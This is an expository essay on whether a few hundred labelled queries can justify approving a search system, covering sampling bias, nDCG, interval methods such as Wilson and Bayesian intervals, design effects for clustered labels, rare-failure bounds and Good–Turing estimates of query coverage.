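# Can a few hundred labelled queries represent what users ask a search system?

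## What is claimed when a search system is approved on a labelled query set

A search system takes a query, usually a few typed words, and returns a ranked list of documents, web pages or products. People cannot tell from a system's design alone how good those lists will be, because a theory that predicts performance without a test has yet to be found, as Sanderson (2010) notes in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*. Organisations therefore test search systems, usually on a labelled query set, which is a collection of queries for which people have judged the results a search system returns. When the British government replaced the search engine on GOV.UK, its public website, the team built prototypes of different engines, ran queries on them and reviewed the results using lists of relevance ratings, according to *A new search engine for GOV.UK* (2024).

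Labelled query sets vary a lot in size, and the limit is mostly the labour of judging results. *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com* (2026) describes a test on 100 queries from the retailer's logs. In *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure* (2011), Zobel, Webber and colleagues put the major search companies' collections at several thousand queries. In *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (2014), Lewandowski compared Google and Bing by paying people to judge both engines' top ten results, which took about 20 minutes per query. At that rate, 300 queries would take 100 hours.

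### From a log to a score

The team first draws queries from a sampling frame, which is a list or log of queries. It runs the search system on each query and keeps the top results. Assessors read those results and give each one a relevance label, a judgment of how well it answers the query. The label can be a yes or no or a grade on a scale, depending on the team. A formula turns the labels for each query into a score, and the team averages the scores.

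The simplest formula is success in the top five. A query scores 1 if at least one of its first five results is relevant and 0 if none is, so the average is the share of queries the system succeeds on. According to The Noisy Channel (2012), Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at the US standards institute NIST, proposed a similar measure of failure, the percentage of queries with no relevant result in the first ten.

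Success in the top five is the same whether the good result came first or fifth. A common alternative, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), accounts for both order and grades. Each result is given points for its grade; Clough and Sanderson, in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, give the example of 2 for relevant, 1 for partially relevant and 0 for the rest. The points are reduced more for results further down the list, then added up. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1. In a worked example from GOV.UK's documentation, *Search quality metrics*, the query "harry potter" scored about 0.63.

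That figure compares the system's ranking with the best possible ordering of the documents that exist, so it can't be read as the share of satisfied users. If the collection holds only one partially relevant page for a query, the query scores a perfect 1 as soon as that page comes first. Success in the top five is a cruder measure of whether people find what they need, but it can be interpreted on its own.

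Suppose an organisation has a search tool for its own staff, and a log records each search on its own line. The team draws 300 lines at random from last month's log, runs those queries through the tool and labels the results. For 255 of the 300 queries, there is a relevant result in the top five, so the score is 85%.

### Three claims on one number

Someone who approves the tool on this evidence may be making any of three claims. The threshold claim is that the average quality users get is above some level, such as 80% of queries answered well. The comparison claim is that this tool is better than another, such as the one it would replace. The no-failure claim is that the tool doesn't fail badly on any important kind of query. The 255 successes are relevant to all three claims, but the sample has to meet different conditions for each.

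The claim that a search system meets its approval threshold is about the query distribution, the probability with which each possible query arrives at the deployed system. The team observes that 255 of these 300 queries succeeded and infers that about 85% of what users send succeeds. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction for tests of language models, between "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that two models can differ significantly on the former and not on the latter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as random draws from a hypothetical, unseen population of questions. A search team has a real population of queries, most of it in a log, and can draw from it at random. If a colleague instead picks queries that seem typical,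 the team has no basis for the inference.

A claim that one system is better than another requires both to answer the same queries. Queries differ in difficulty, and *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval* (Voorhees, 2008) reports that the user and topic affect scores more than the system does. If each system gets a different set of 300 queries, one can score higher because its queries were easier. A shared set allows their scores to be compared query by query. Assessors must also label the results of both systems. Teams commonly count unlabelled results as irrelevant, so a new system loses points when it finds good pages that nobody has labelled. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (MacAvaney and Soldaini, 2023) calls these missing labels "holes".

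A comparison between two systems can be reliable even if the sample has some faults. If the set is a little too easy for both systems, the difference between their scores may hardly change. But an unrepresentative mix of queries can distort the comparison when the size of that difference depends on the kind of query, as it did for Google and Bing in Lewandowski's test. For navigational queries, where the user wants one particular site, Google put the right page first 95.3% of the time and Bing 76.6%. For informational queries, where the user wants to read about a topic, 82.0% of Google's top-ten results were relevant, against 79.3% of Bing's. A set of only informational queries would have made the two engines look nearly equal, and Lewandowski found that most earlier studies had used only such queries.

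An average is poor evidence for the no-failure claim. In the running example, the score is 85% whether the 45 failed queries are scattered across topics or include every query about parental leave. A query type (a group of queries treated as the same kind of request) that makes up 1% of traffic will appear about three times among 300 random queries. If the tool fails on every query of that type, the average drops by at most one point. Three queries are also too few to tell whether the tool handles the type badly or the failures were bad luck.

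Users may care about such failures more than the average implies. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track* (2003), which describes an evaluation exercise on poorly performing topics, argues that users remember abject failures and that relatively few are enough to make people distrust a system and stop using it. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, Voorhees (2005) used 250 test topics to study measures that emphasize the worst results, and found the geometric mean promising. It multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. Two queries that score 0.5 each have the same ordinary average as two that score 0.9 and 0.1, but their geometric means are 0.5 and 0.3. The geometric mean therefore makes failures within the labelled set more visible, but it can't reveal failures on types of query missing from the set. Query coverage, the share of traffic whose query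 type occurs in the labelled set, shows how much traffic those missing types make up.

### Random error and bias

If the team drew another 300 lines from the same log, it would probably not get 255 successes again. It might get 249 or 262. This variation is random error, and it shrinks as the set grows. It is typically about two percentage points with 300 queries and would be about a fifth of a point with 30,000.

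Unlike sampling error, bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose the log stores a search only when the user clicked on a result. Suppose also that searches without a click make up a fifth of real traffic, and that the tool answers 45% of those well and 85% of the others. The true figure is then 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45, or 77%, which is below the 80% threshold. A sample of 300 from this log will give a figure somewhere near 85%, and a sample of 30,000 will give one very close to 85%. The larger sample only makes the estimate for clicked searches more precise, yet the team would approve the tool with more confidence than before.

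This has also happened outside search, in national surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, each with more than 10,000 respondents, that persistently overestimated uptake compared with the official count. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The larger survey's intervals were tiny and had essentially no chance of coming near the true value, because the method accounts for random error but not for who responds. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the survey's side, accepted that the survey had overestimated uptake and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy, but disputed that the data were worth very little. For purposes such as allocating resources between places, it put the effective sample size at thousands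 or tens of thousands of responses a week. That seems right, and the same holds for search. A bias that shifts all the scores in the same direction undermines a claim that a system meets a threshold, but can leave comparisons between scores usable.

A wrong sampling frame is easy to overlook because the labelled set itself does not reveal the error. Zobel and colleagues list biased query selection among the sources of error that the field has insufficiently recognised. Even a carefully chosen frame has limited coverage. Lewandowski sampled from the log of T-Online, a German portal with 2.9% of the country's searches, and conceded that the sample can represent only that engine. The sample in the running example represents only last month. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) lists changing user needs and changing documents among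 the known weaknesses of fixed test sets, and drawing more queries from last month's log does not help with either.

### Three hundred labels or three hundred queries

"We tested on 300 labelled examples" can describe two very different efforts. The team may have judged results for 300 queries, or it may have taken 30 queries and judged ten results for each. Both produce at least 300 relevance labels. (The running example, with five results per query, needs up to 1,500.)

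The ten labels under one query are correlated, so they provide less evidence than ten independent labels would. If the tool treats "leave policy" as a question about leaving the company, most of the ten results will be wrong. Survey statisticians measure this loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1). Here *n* is the average number of labels per query and ρ is the correlation between labels that share a query. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels. With ten labels per query and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 labels from 30 queries are equivalent to about 55 independent labels. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 30, the number of queries.

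Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate random error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that in two popular tests of language models, standard errors, which measure the typical size of random error, could be more than three times as large once the calculation allowed for related questions. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a standard error three times as large means the data held about a ninth of the information they seemed to.

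Clough and Sanderson report evidence that, for a fixed budget, making fewer judgments on each of more queries gives a more reliable evaluation. An organisation that wants to know how one tool serves its users should therefore label more queries. Judging more results per query is still useful for some purposes. Computing nDCG over ten results requires ten labels per query, and a deeply judged set is easier to reuse because a later system is more likely to return results that already have labels.

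### Traffic and distinct queries

An average also depends on what counts as one query. A traffic-weighted average counts a query each time users send it, while an average over distinct queries gives a search typed by thousands of people the same weight as a search typed by one.

In the T-Online log, a group of queries can make up a large share of the distinct queries but a much smaller share of the traffic. Lewandowski sorted about 30.5 million searches by the popularity of the query and divided them into ten parts of equal traffic. The most popular tenth contained 16 distinct queries, and the least popular tenth contained 643,393. The two least popular tenths together held about three quarters of the distinct queries and a fifth of the traffic.

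If an engine answers 95% of queries well in the top 80% of that log and 50% in the bottom 20%, its traffic-weighted score is 86%. Its average over distinct queries is 61%. Both numbers are correct, but only the traffic-weighted one describes a typical search, so only it suits the threshold claim. The lower figure is the more useful warning for the no-failure claim.

The 300 queries in the running example come from log lines with all repetitions left in, so a popular query may appear several times and the plain average is already weighted by traffic. If an analyst removes duplicates from the log before the draw, the 85% becomes an estimate for distinct queries instead of traffic. Quotas can also make the plain average differ from the average over traffic. IKEA's 100 queries consist of 35 with a single attribute, 35 with several and 30 product names, so their plain average describes IKEA's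 traffic only if shoppers search in about those proportions.

### What test collections were built to do

Search researchers have used sets of this kind for some seventy years, mostly to compare systems, but the threshold claim also dates from the start. In 1953 Cyril Cleverdon and his collaborator Thorne built a small test for library catalogues. Thorne's account, which Sanderson quotes, describes a method close to the running example. The tester logs the questions that users put to the catalogue, prepares 100 test questions believed to be typical of the log, and uses them to assess the catalogue's "probability of success". Cleverdon and Thorne instead wrote their questions from documents they knew a library held.

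Cleverdon's later experiments at Cranfield in England, which gave the tradition its name, did not draw on users' logs either. For the first Cranfield collection, the experimenters designed 1,200 questions, each meant to retrieve one of 18,000 papers. For the second, Cleverdon asked researchers to write down the problem addressed by each of about 200 papers they had written, which yielded 221 questions over 1,400 documents. These were problems scientists had actually worked on, but they were not sampled from a larger set of questions. As in a laboratory, the Cranfield experiments held the documents, questions and judgments fixed so that only the system varied. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has funded since 1992, applied the design to far larger collections.

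In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees sets out the simplifying assumptions behind the design. It assumes that a document is relevant if it is on the same topic as the query, that its relevance does not depend on other documents, and that all relevant documents are equally desirable. It also assumes that the user's need stays the same throughout, that one set of judgments represents all users, and that the assessors have found every relevant document. MacAvaney and Soldaini add that the questions must represent what users need.

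Critics object that people disagree about relevance and that laboratory results are not representative of working systems. Voorhees replies that the goal is to compare systems, and the evidence offered is good for that purpose. When researchers compared systems on 48 TREC questions using three independent sets of judgments, the ranking stayed much the same whichever set they used, although the scores changed. Voorhees therefore calls absolute scores "not meaningful", since they vary with the assessor and do not account for differences in how people phrase a query. Commercial practice often takes a similar approach. In *Evaluate search quality*, Google Cloud tells customers to keep one sample query set for all evaluations of a data store, and uses the resulting metrics to rank configurations.

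Drawing the queries at random from a live log solves part of this problem, because evaluators no longer have to assume that the queries represent users, at least for the period of the log. But the score still depends on the assessor. Lewandowski's jurors saw only the bare queries, and Lewandowski concedes that they may have been too generous, which could partly explain why both engines reached about 80% on informational queries. The comparison still held because the generosity applied to both engines. When an organisation tests a single tool against a fixed threshold, however, generous judging can decide whether the tool passes. If a stricter assessor rejected the top-five results for 30 of the 255 successful queries, the score would fall from 85% to 75%, below the 80% threshold, even though the tool and the queries were the same.

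## What sampling theory says about one system's score

In the running example, the tool put a relevant result in the top five for 255 of 300 queries, or 85%. The true success rate, meaning the share of all searches that the tool answers well, is probably not exactly 85%. Sampling theory gives a range for it using only the score, the sample size, and the fact that the team drew the log lines at random. The range accounts only for random error, not for bias in the log or the labels.

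### Sample size and traffic volume

Let *p* be the true success rate. A search drawn at random scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of successes in *n* draws has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a share divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

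standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.85 and *n* at 300, the standard error is 2.06 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many queries, 1,200 instead of 300.

The formula does not include the number of searches in the log, which matters only through a small correction. Because the team won't draw the same log line twice, statisticians multiply the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) for a log of *N* lines. This lowers the standard error from 2.06 points to 1.96 if the log holds 3,000 searches, but leaves it at 2.06 if the log holds a million. So at the same success rate, 300 random queries measure a national search engine about as precisely as they measure a search tool for one office.

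Even the small discount is usually a mistake here, because it applies to claims about last month's searches. The person approving the tool cares about next month's searches, and last month's entire log is only a sample for judging those. A busier service probably receives more kinds of request, and 300 queries will then miss more of them, which lowers query coverage but doesn't affect the precision of the average.

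The formula also requires independent draws. People often rephrase a search that failed, so neighbouring lines in a log tend to succeed or fail together. The draws are still independent if the team draws each line separately from the whole log, even if a popular query appears more than once. They are not independent if the team picks 30 users and keeps ten searches from each.

### Four ways to compute an interval

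The textbook 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 255 successes in 300, it runs from 81.0% to 89.0%. This normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald interval, uses the observed score in place of the unknown true rate to compute the standard error. When the score is 100%, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so 30 successes in 30 tries would give an interval of exactly 100% even though the tool might still fail on other queries.

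The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. To build it, one takes each possible true rate in turn, works out the standard error which that rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the tool's true rate were 80%, the standard error would be 2.31 points and the observed 85% would be 2.17 standard errors away, so 80% is out. At 80.5% the distance is almost exactly 1.96. The same happens at 88.6% on the other side. Setting the distance equal to 1.96 gives a quadratic equation in the true rate, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

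(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed score and *z* is 1.96. For the running example, the Wilson interval is 80.5% to 88.6%. It extends further below the score than above it because random error is smaller when the true rate is closer to 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which 255 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 255 or fewer would. This guarantees that the method captures the true value in at least 95% of samples, whatever that value is, but it makes the interval wider. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee. In the running example, the upper end rises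 only from 88.6% to 88.8%, and the lower end hardly moves.

To compute a Bayesian interval, one starts with a prior, a distribution of what one believes about the true rate before seeing results, and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 255 and 1 + 45. Its middle 95% again runs from 80.5% to 88.6%.

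Although the numbers agree, the Bayesian 95% is the probability, given the prior, that this tool's true rate lies in the interval, whereas the confidence interval's 95% is the method's success rate over repeated samples. The Bayesian calculation also gives a probability of about 98.5% that the true rate is above 80%, which an approver may find more useful. The usual objection is that the prior is arbitrary, but with 300 queries a flat prior hardly changes the result, since it has the weight of one extra success and one extra failure. A prior that reflected the team's strong belief in its own tool would change the result more.

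### How well the intervals work

Checking an interval method requires knowing the true value, which in practice means using calculation or simulation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to check intervals for tests of language models, where many evaluators use the normal approximation. (The central limit theorem, or CLT, justifies this approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

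With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5% of the time. A multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96 would give the same coverage, so the intervals were in effect about a tenth too narrow. Coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

They accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they reply that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large samples. That seems right, although a shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions seems tolerable. That figure is an average over all true rates, and the approximation does worst when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

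Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations for samples of up to 100. These include the bootstrap, a popular way to compute an interval without a formula. An analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and computes its average. The analyst repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value in the simulated pass/fail tests. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval whose prior has the weight of half a success and half a failure.

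| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.1% |

The bootstrap does about as badly as the normal approximation, and for a similar reason. If every query in the sample succeeded, every resample also contains only successes, so the interval again shrinks to a point. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not fix this for pass/fail scores. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and recommends Wilson for pass/fail scores at any size.

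These simulations are deliberately harsh, with seven of the twelve true pass rates at or below 10% or at or above 90%. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full-benchmark average as the truth, the bootstrap interval contained that average 85.5% of the time with 15 items and 95.3% with 100. The warning therefore matters much more for a sample of 15 or 30 than for one of 100.

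For an overall score like 255 out of 300, the choice of interval method makes almost no difference. Brown and colleagues found that above 40 observations, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and a simplified version of Wilson's are very similar. In the running example, the normal approximation differs from them by less than half a percentage point at either end. But a few hundred queries don't make the normal approximation reliable in every case. Brown and colleagues calculated that for an event with a true rate of 0.5%, the 95% normal-approximation interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations and 79.2% of the time with 592. Such jumps happen because counts are whole numbers, so a tiny change in sample size can mean that one likely count no longer gives an interval containing the true rate. A team that measures rare failures or looks at small parts of its sample should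 still use Wilson.

### One topic at a time

Suppose 30 of the 300 queries are about expenses, and the tool answers 26 of them well. The score is 87%, a little above the overall figure, but the Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 95%. The tool could therefore be failing anywhere from about 5% to 30% of expenses searches. The normal approximation would give 74.5% to 98.8%, so the choice of method matters at this sample size. The team can't tell whether expenses searches meet an 80% threshold, even though it can for traffic as a whole.

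Breaking the sample into many topics also makes it more likely that some topic will look bad by chance. Imagine ten topics with 30 queries each, and a tool whose true success rate is 85% on every one. Any given topic has about a 7% chance of scoring 22 out of 30 or lower, and there is about a 51% chance that at least one of the ten will. A team whose worst topic scores 73% therefore can't tell from those 30 queries whether the weakness is real, but it can use the result to decide where to label more. To know the success rate on expenses as precisely as the overall rate, the team needs about 300 expenses queries, which it can get by sampling that part of the traffic separately.

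### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the team also checks for a more serious failure, in which the tool shows an employee's confidential file to a colleague, and finds no cases in 300 searches. The normal approximation then gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which reports many rates close to zero, uses Wilson intervals partly to avoid this false certainty.

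If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent searches is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *q* is 0.99%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a team that sees none can rule out rates above about 1% with one-sided 95% confidence. One-sided means that the whole 5% risk of error is the risk that the true rate is above the bound. For *n* searches without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so 30 searches rule out only rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

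Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of language models and credits the formal bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). If a system fails 1% of the time, a test must require 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. Kaur argues that clean results are still informative about common failures, though nearly uninformative about rare ones, and that one can compute where the change happens.

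Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Each search has a 0.99 probability of being clean at the first rate and 0.995 at the second, so the probability of 300 clean searches at the first rate is about 0.22 times that at the second. A clean sample therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 4.5 in favour of the lower rate. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, 300 clean searches shift the odds by a factor of only 1.16, and the team would learn more from a single failure than from none. By Kaur's formula, a single failure becomes the more informative result in a sample of 300 when the failure rate is below about 0.23%.

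For rare failures, it is often more efficient to test for them deliberately than to draw more random queries. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of a test that a bad system would fail nine times in ten and a good one only one time in ten. Passing that test once provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a failure with a rate of one in a thousand. In the running example, the team could search for the names of files it knows to be confidential. Such queries can show that the access controls are faulty, but the team can't average their results with those of the random 300 because nobody knows how often real users search that way.

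### Turning the interval into an approval rule

An organisation might approve the tool only if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is at least 80%. This is the same as requiring the score to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 80%, with the standard error computed as if the true rate were 80%. For 300 queries, that margin is 4.53 percentage points, so the tool must score at least 84.53%, which takes 254 successes. The tool in the running example has 255, so it passes.

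The choice of interval makes almost no difference to this rule. Clopper–Pearson and the flat-prior Bayesian interval also require 254 successes, and the normal approximation requires 253. The rule's caution matters much more. A tool whose true rate is 85% is five points better than it needs to be, but it gets 255 successes on average, only one more than the required 254, so it passes only about six times in ten.

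A more lenient rule would fail fewer good tools and pass more bad ones. The organisation could approve any tool that scores 80% or more, which takes 240 successes. Or it could reason that only the interval's lower end matters, use a one-sided interval with a multiplier of 1.645, and require 252 successes. The table shows how often a tool would pass each rule.

| True success rate | Needs 240 | Needs 252 | Needs 254 |
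|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 22% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 80% | 53% | 5% | 2% |
| 85% | 99% | 72% | 60% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The numbers in this table come from sampling theory, but the choice of column depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If staff currently have no search tool at all, delaying a good one may do more harm than approving one that is two points too weak, and the 240 rule is defensible. If nurses will use the tool to find dosage instructions, wrongly approving it is much worse. Many organisations probably use the 240 rule without having chosen it, because they only check whether the score is above the threshold.

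A larger sample reduces both errors. If the lower end of the interval must still reach 80%, the team needs about 620 queries for a tool at 85% to pass nine times in ten. A tool at 82% would need about 4,100 queries for the same chance of passing, because it is much closer to the threshold. With 300 queries, an organisation can reliably approve tools that exceed the threshold by a wide margin, but it should expect to reject many that exceed it narrowly, so failing the test is weak evidence that a tool is below 80%.

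The team also has to fix the rule and the number of attempts before seeing the results. A tool at exactly 80% has about a 2% chance of passing the 254 rule once. If the team draws a fresh set of 300 after each failure, the tool has about an 11% chance of passing within five attempts.

### Labels that share a query

All of this assumes one score per query. If the 300 labels instead cover the top ten results for each of 30 queries, and 255 of them are "relevant", the 85% is the share of top-ten results that are relevant, not the share of queries answered well. It is also less certain than a score from 300 separate queries, because labels for the same query are correlated.

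With a within-query correlation of 0.3, Kish's design effect is 3.7, so the 300 labels are worth about 81 independent ones. The standard error is √3.7, or about 1.9, times as large. The Wilson interval widens from 80.5%–88.6% to about 76%–91%, so the tool no longer clears the 80% threshold. Judging more results per query doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number of labels per query can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out for repeated ratings of one item. With ρ at 0.3, each query is worth at most 3.3 independent labels, so 30 queries are worth at most 100.

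Correlations of this size are realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people search-connected language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. The loss was larger in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where intervals that took account of shared prompts and games were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, where voters seldom reuse a prompt, and found that correcting for shared prompts made practically no difference.

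The correlation depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a case where the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. For graded relevance labels, this suggests that the share of results at least partially relevant and the share fully relevant may need different design effects.

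With few queries, the correlation is hard to estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate it precisely. It also warns that the standard correction for clustered data gives standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their simulations. Of the methods they tried on small clustered datasets, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

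When every query has the same number of labels, a search team can compute the share of relevant results for each query and treat those 30 shares as the data. The sample size is then 30, and the team doesn't need to estimate the correlation within queries separately.

### Intervals for graded scores

The same approach works for nDCG, which also gives each query a single score between 0 and 1. The standard error of the average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the per-query scores and *n* is the number of queries. Suppose 300 queries have a mean nDCG of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.017, and the normal-approximation interval is about 0.67 to 0.73.

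For pass/fail scores with the same average of 0.70, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.75. Scores between 0 and 1 with a given average vary most when each is either 0 or 1, so a graded measure usually gives a narrower interval than a pass/fail one. nDCG is still harder to interpret, so a narrower interval doesn't make it the better basis for approval.

Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals require each score to be 0 or 1, so they are not suitable for graded scores. For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a logit-*t* interval. The analyst converts the average *m* to log odds, ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)), builds the interval on that scale using the *t* distribution, and converts the ends back, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. The *t* distribution allows for uncertainty about the standard deviation. In Arawjo's simulations, the interval contained the true value in about 95% of samples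 at every size from 15 to 100. The ordinary bootstrap interval contained it in 86.2% of samples at 15 items and 94.0% at 100.

With 300 queries the two methods will usually agree closely, but the bootstrap also works for measures that are not simple averages, such as the geometric mean. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for large evaluations, offers a version that corrects for bias and skew in the resampled scores. Either version should resample whole queries with all their labels, because resampling individual labels would make the interval too narrow.

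## Estimating how much of the traffic a labelled set covers

The interval from 80.5% to 88.6% describes the average over all searches. It doesn't measure how many kinds of request the 300 queries include. That matters for the no-failure claim, because the team can't notice failures on a kind of request that is missing from the sample.

The calculation for rare failures also applies to query types. A random sample of 300 queries has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of missing a type that makes up 1% of traffic. For a type that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Missing one such type matters little, but a service may have hundreds. If 200 types each make up 0.1% of traffic, the sample will miss about 148 of them on average, which together account for 14.8% of searches.

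### Missing mass and query coverage

Let *p*ⱼ be the share of traffic that belongs to query type *j*, and let *N*ⱼ be the number of labelled queries of that type. The missing mass *M* is the total share of the types with no labelled query, and query coverage is the rest:

*M* = sum of *p*ⱼ over all types with *N*ⱼ = 0

query coverage = 1 − *M*

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example with four types, a, b, c and d. If three draws produce b, c and b, the missing mass is the share of a plus the share of d. Missing mass and coverage both measure shares of traffic rather than numbers of types, so a set can lack most of the types and still have high coverage if the missing ones are rare.

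The missing mass depends on both the unknown traffic shares and which queries the team drew, so a second sample of 300 would have a different missing mass. A confidence interval for it still makes sense, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) explains. It differs from an interval for the success rate only in that each repeated sample has its own true value.

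### The Good–Turing estimate

The team doesn't know the traffic shares, and a type that never occurred leaves no trace in the sample. It is surprising, then, that a good estimate of the missing mass needs only one count, the number of types that occur exactly once. Statisticians call these types singletons and write their number as *f*₁. The Good–Turing estimate is

estimated missing mass = *f*₁/*n*

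Alan Turing devised the Good-Turing estimator while working on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to Chang and colleagues, Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

We can see this by setting aside each of the 300 queries in turn and checking whether its type occurs among the other 299. If it doesn't, a team with only those 299 queries would have met a new type on its next draw. This happens exactly when the query is the only one of its type, so the share of the 300 trials that produce a new type is *f*₁/300.

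The algebra gives the same result. A type with share *p* is absent from *n* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all types. It occurs exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by *n* shows that the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only in the exponent, because *f*₁/*n* estimates the missing mass of a sample with one query fewer. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) gives a short proof that the estimate is too high on average by at most 1/*n*, or a third of a percentage point for 300 queries.

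Suppose the team in the running example sorts its 300 queries into 100 types. Of these, 42 occur once, 20 occur twice, and the other 38 account for the remaining 218 queries. The estimated missing mass is 42/300, or 14%, and query coverage is about 86%. *On species richness and rarefaction* describes a refined version that also uses the number of types that occur twice. It gives 13.96%, so the refinement isn't worth using here.

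### How far the estimate can be off

In 1983 Warren Esty published a normal approximation for the error of the estimate. With *f*₂ as the number of types that occur exactly twice, the standard error is

√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁/*n*) + 2*f*₂) / *n*

In the example, the standard error is √(42 × 0.86 + 40)/300, or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is 14% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 8.3% to 19.7%. Zhang and Zhang (2009) proved in *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage* that the approximation holds for a wider family of distributions than Esty had shown. Rajaraman and colleagues' formula for the estimator's mean squared error has the same form.

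The types that occur twice enter the formula because they indicate how large the missing types may be. A type common enough to occur twice could easily have been missed, which would have added noticeably to the missing mass. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the variance of the missing mass is at most 2/*n*² times the expected number of types that occur twice. With 20 such types, the standard deviation of the missing mass between samples would be at most about 2.1 points.

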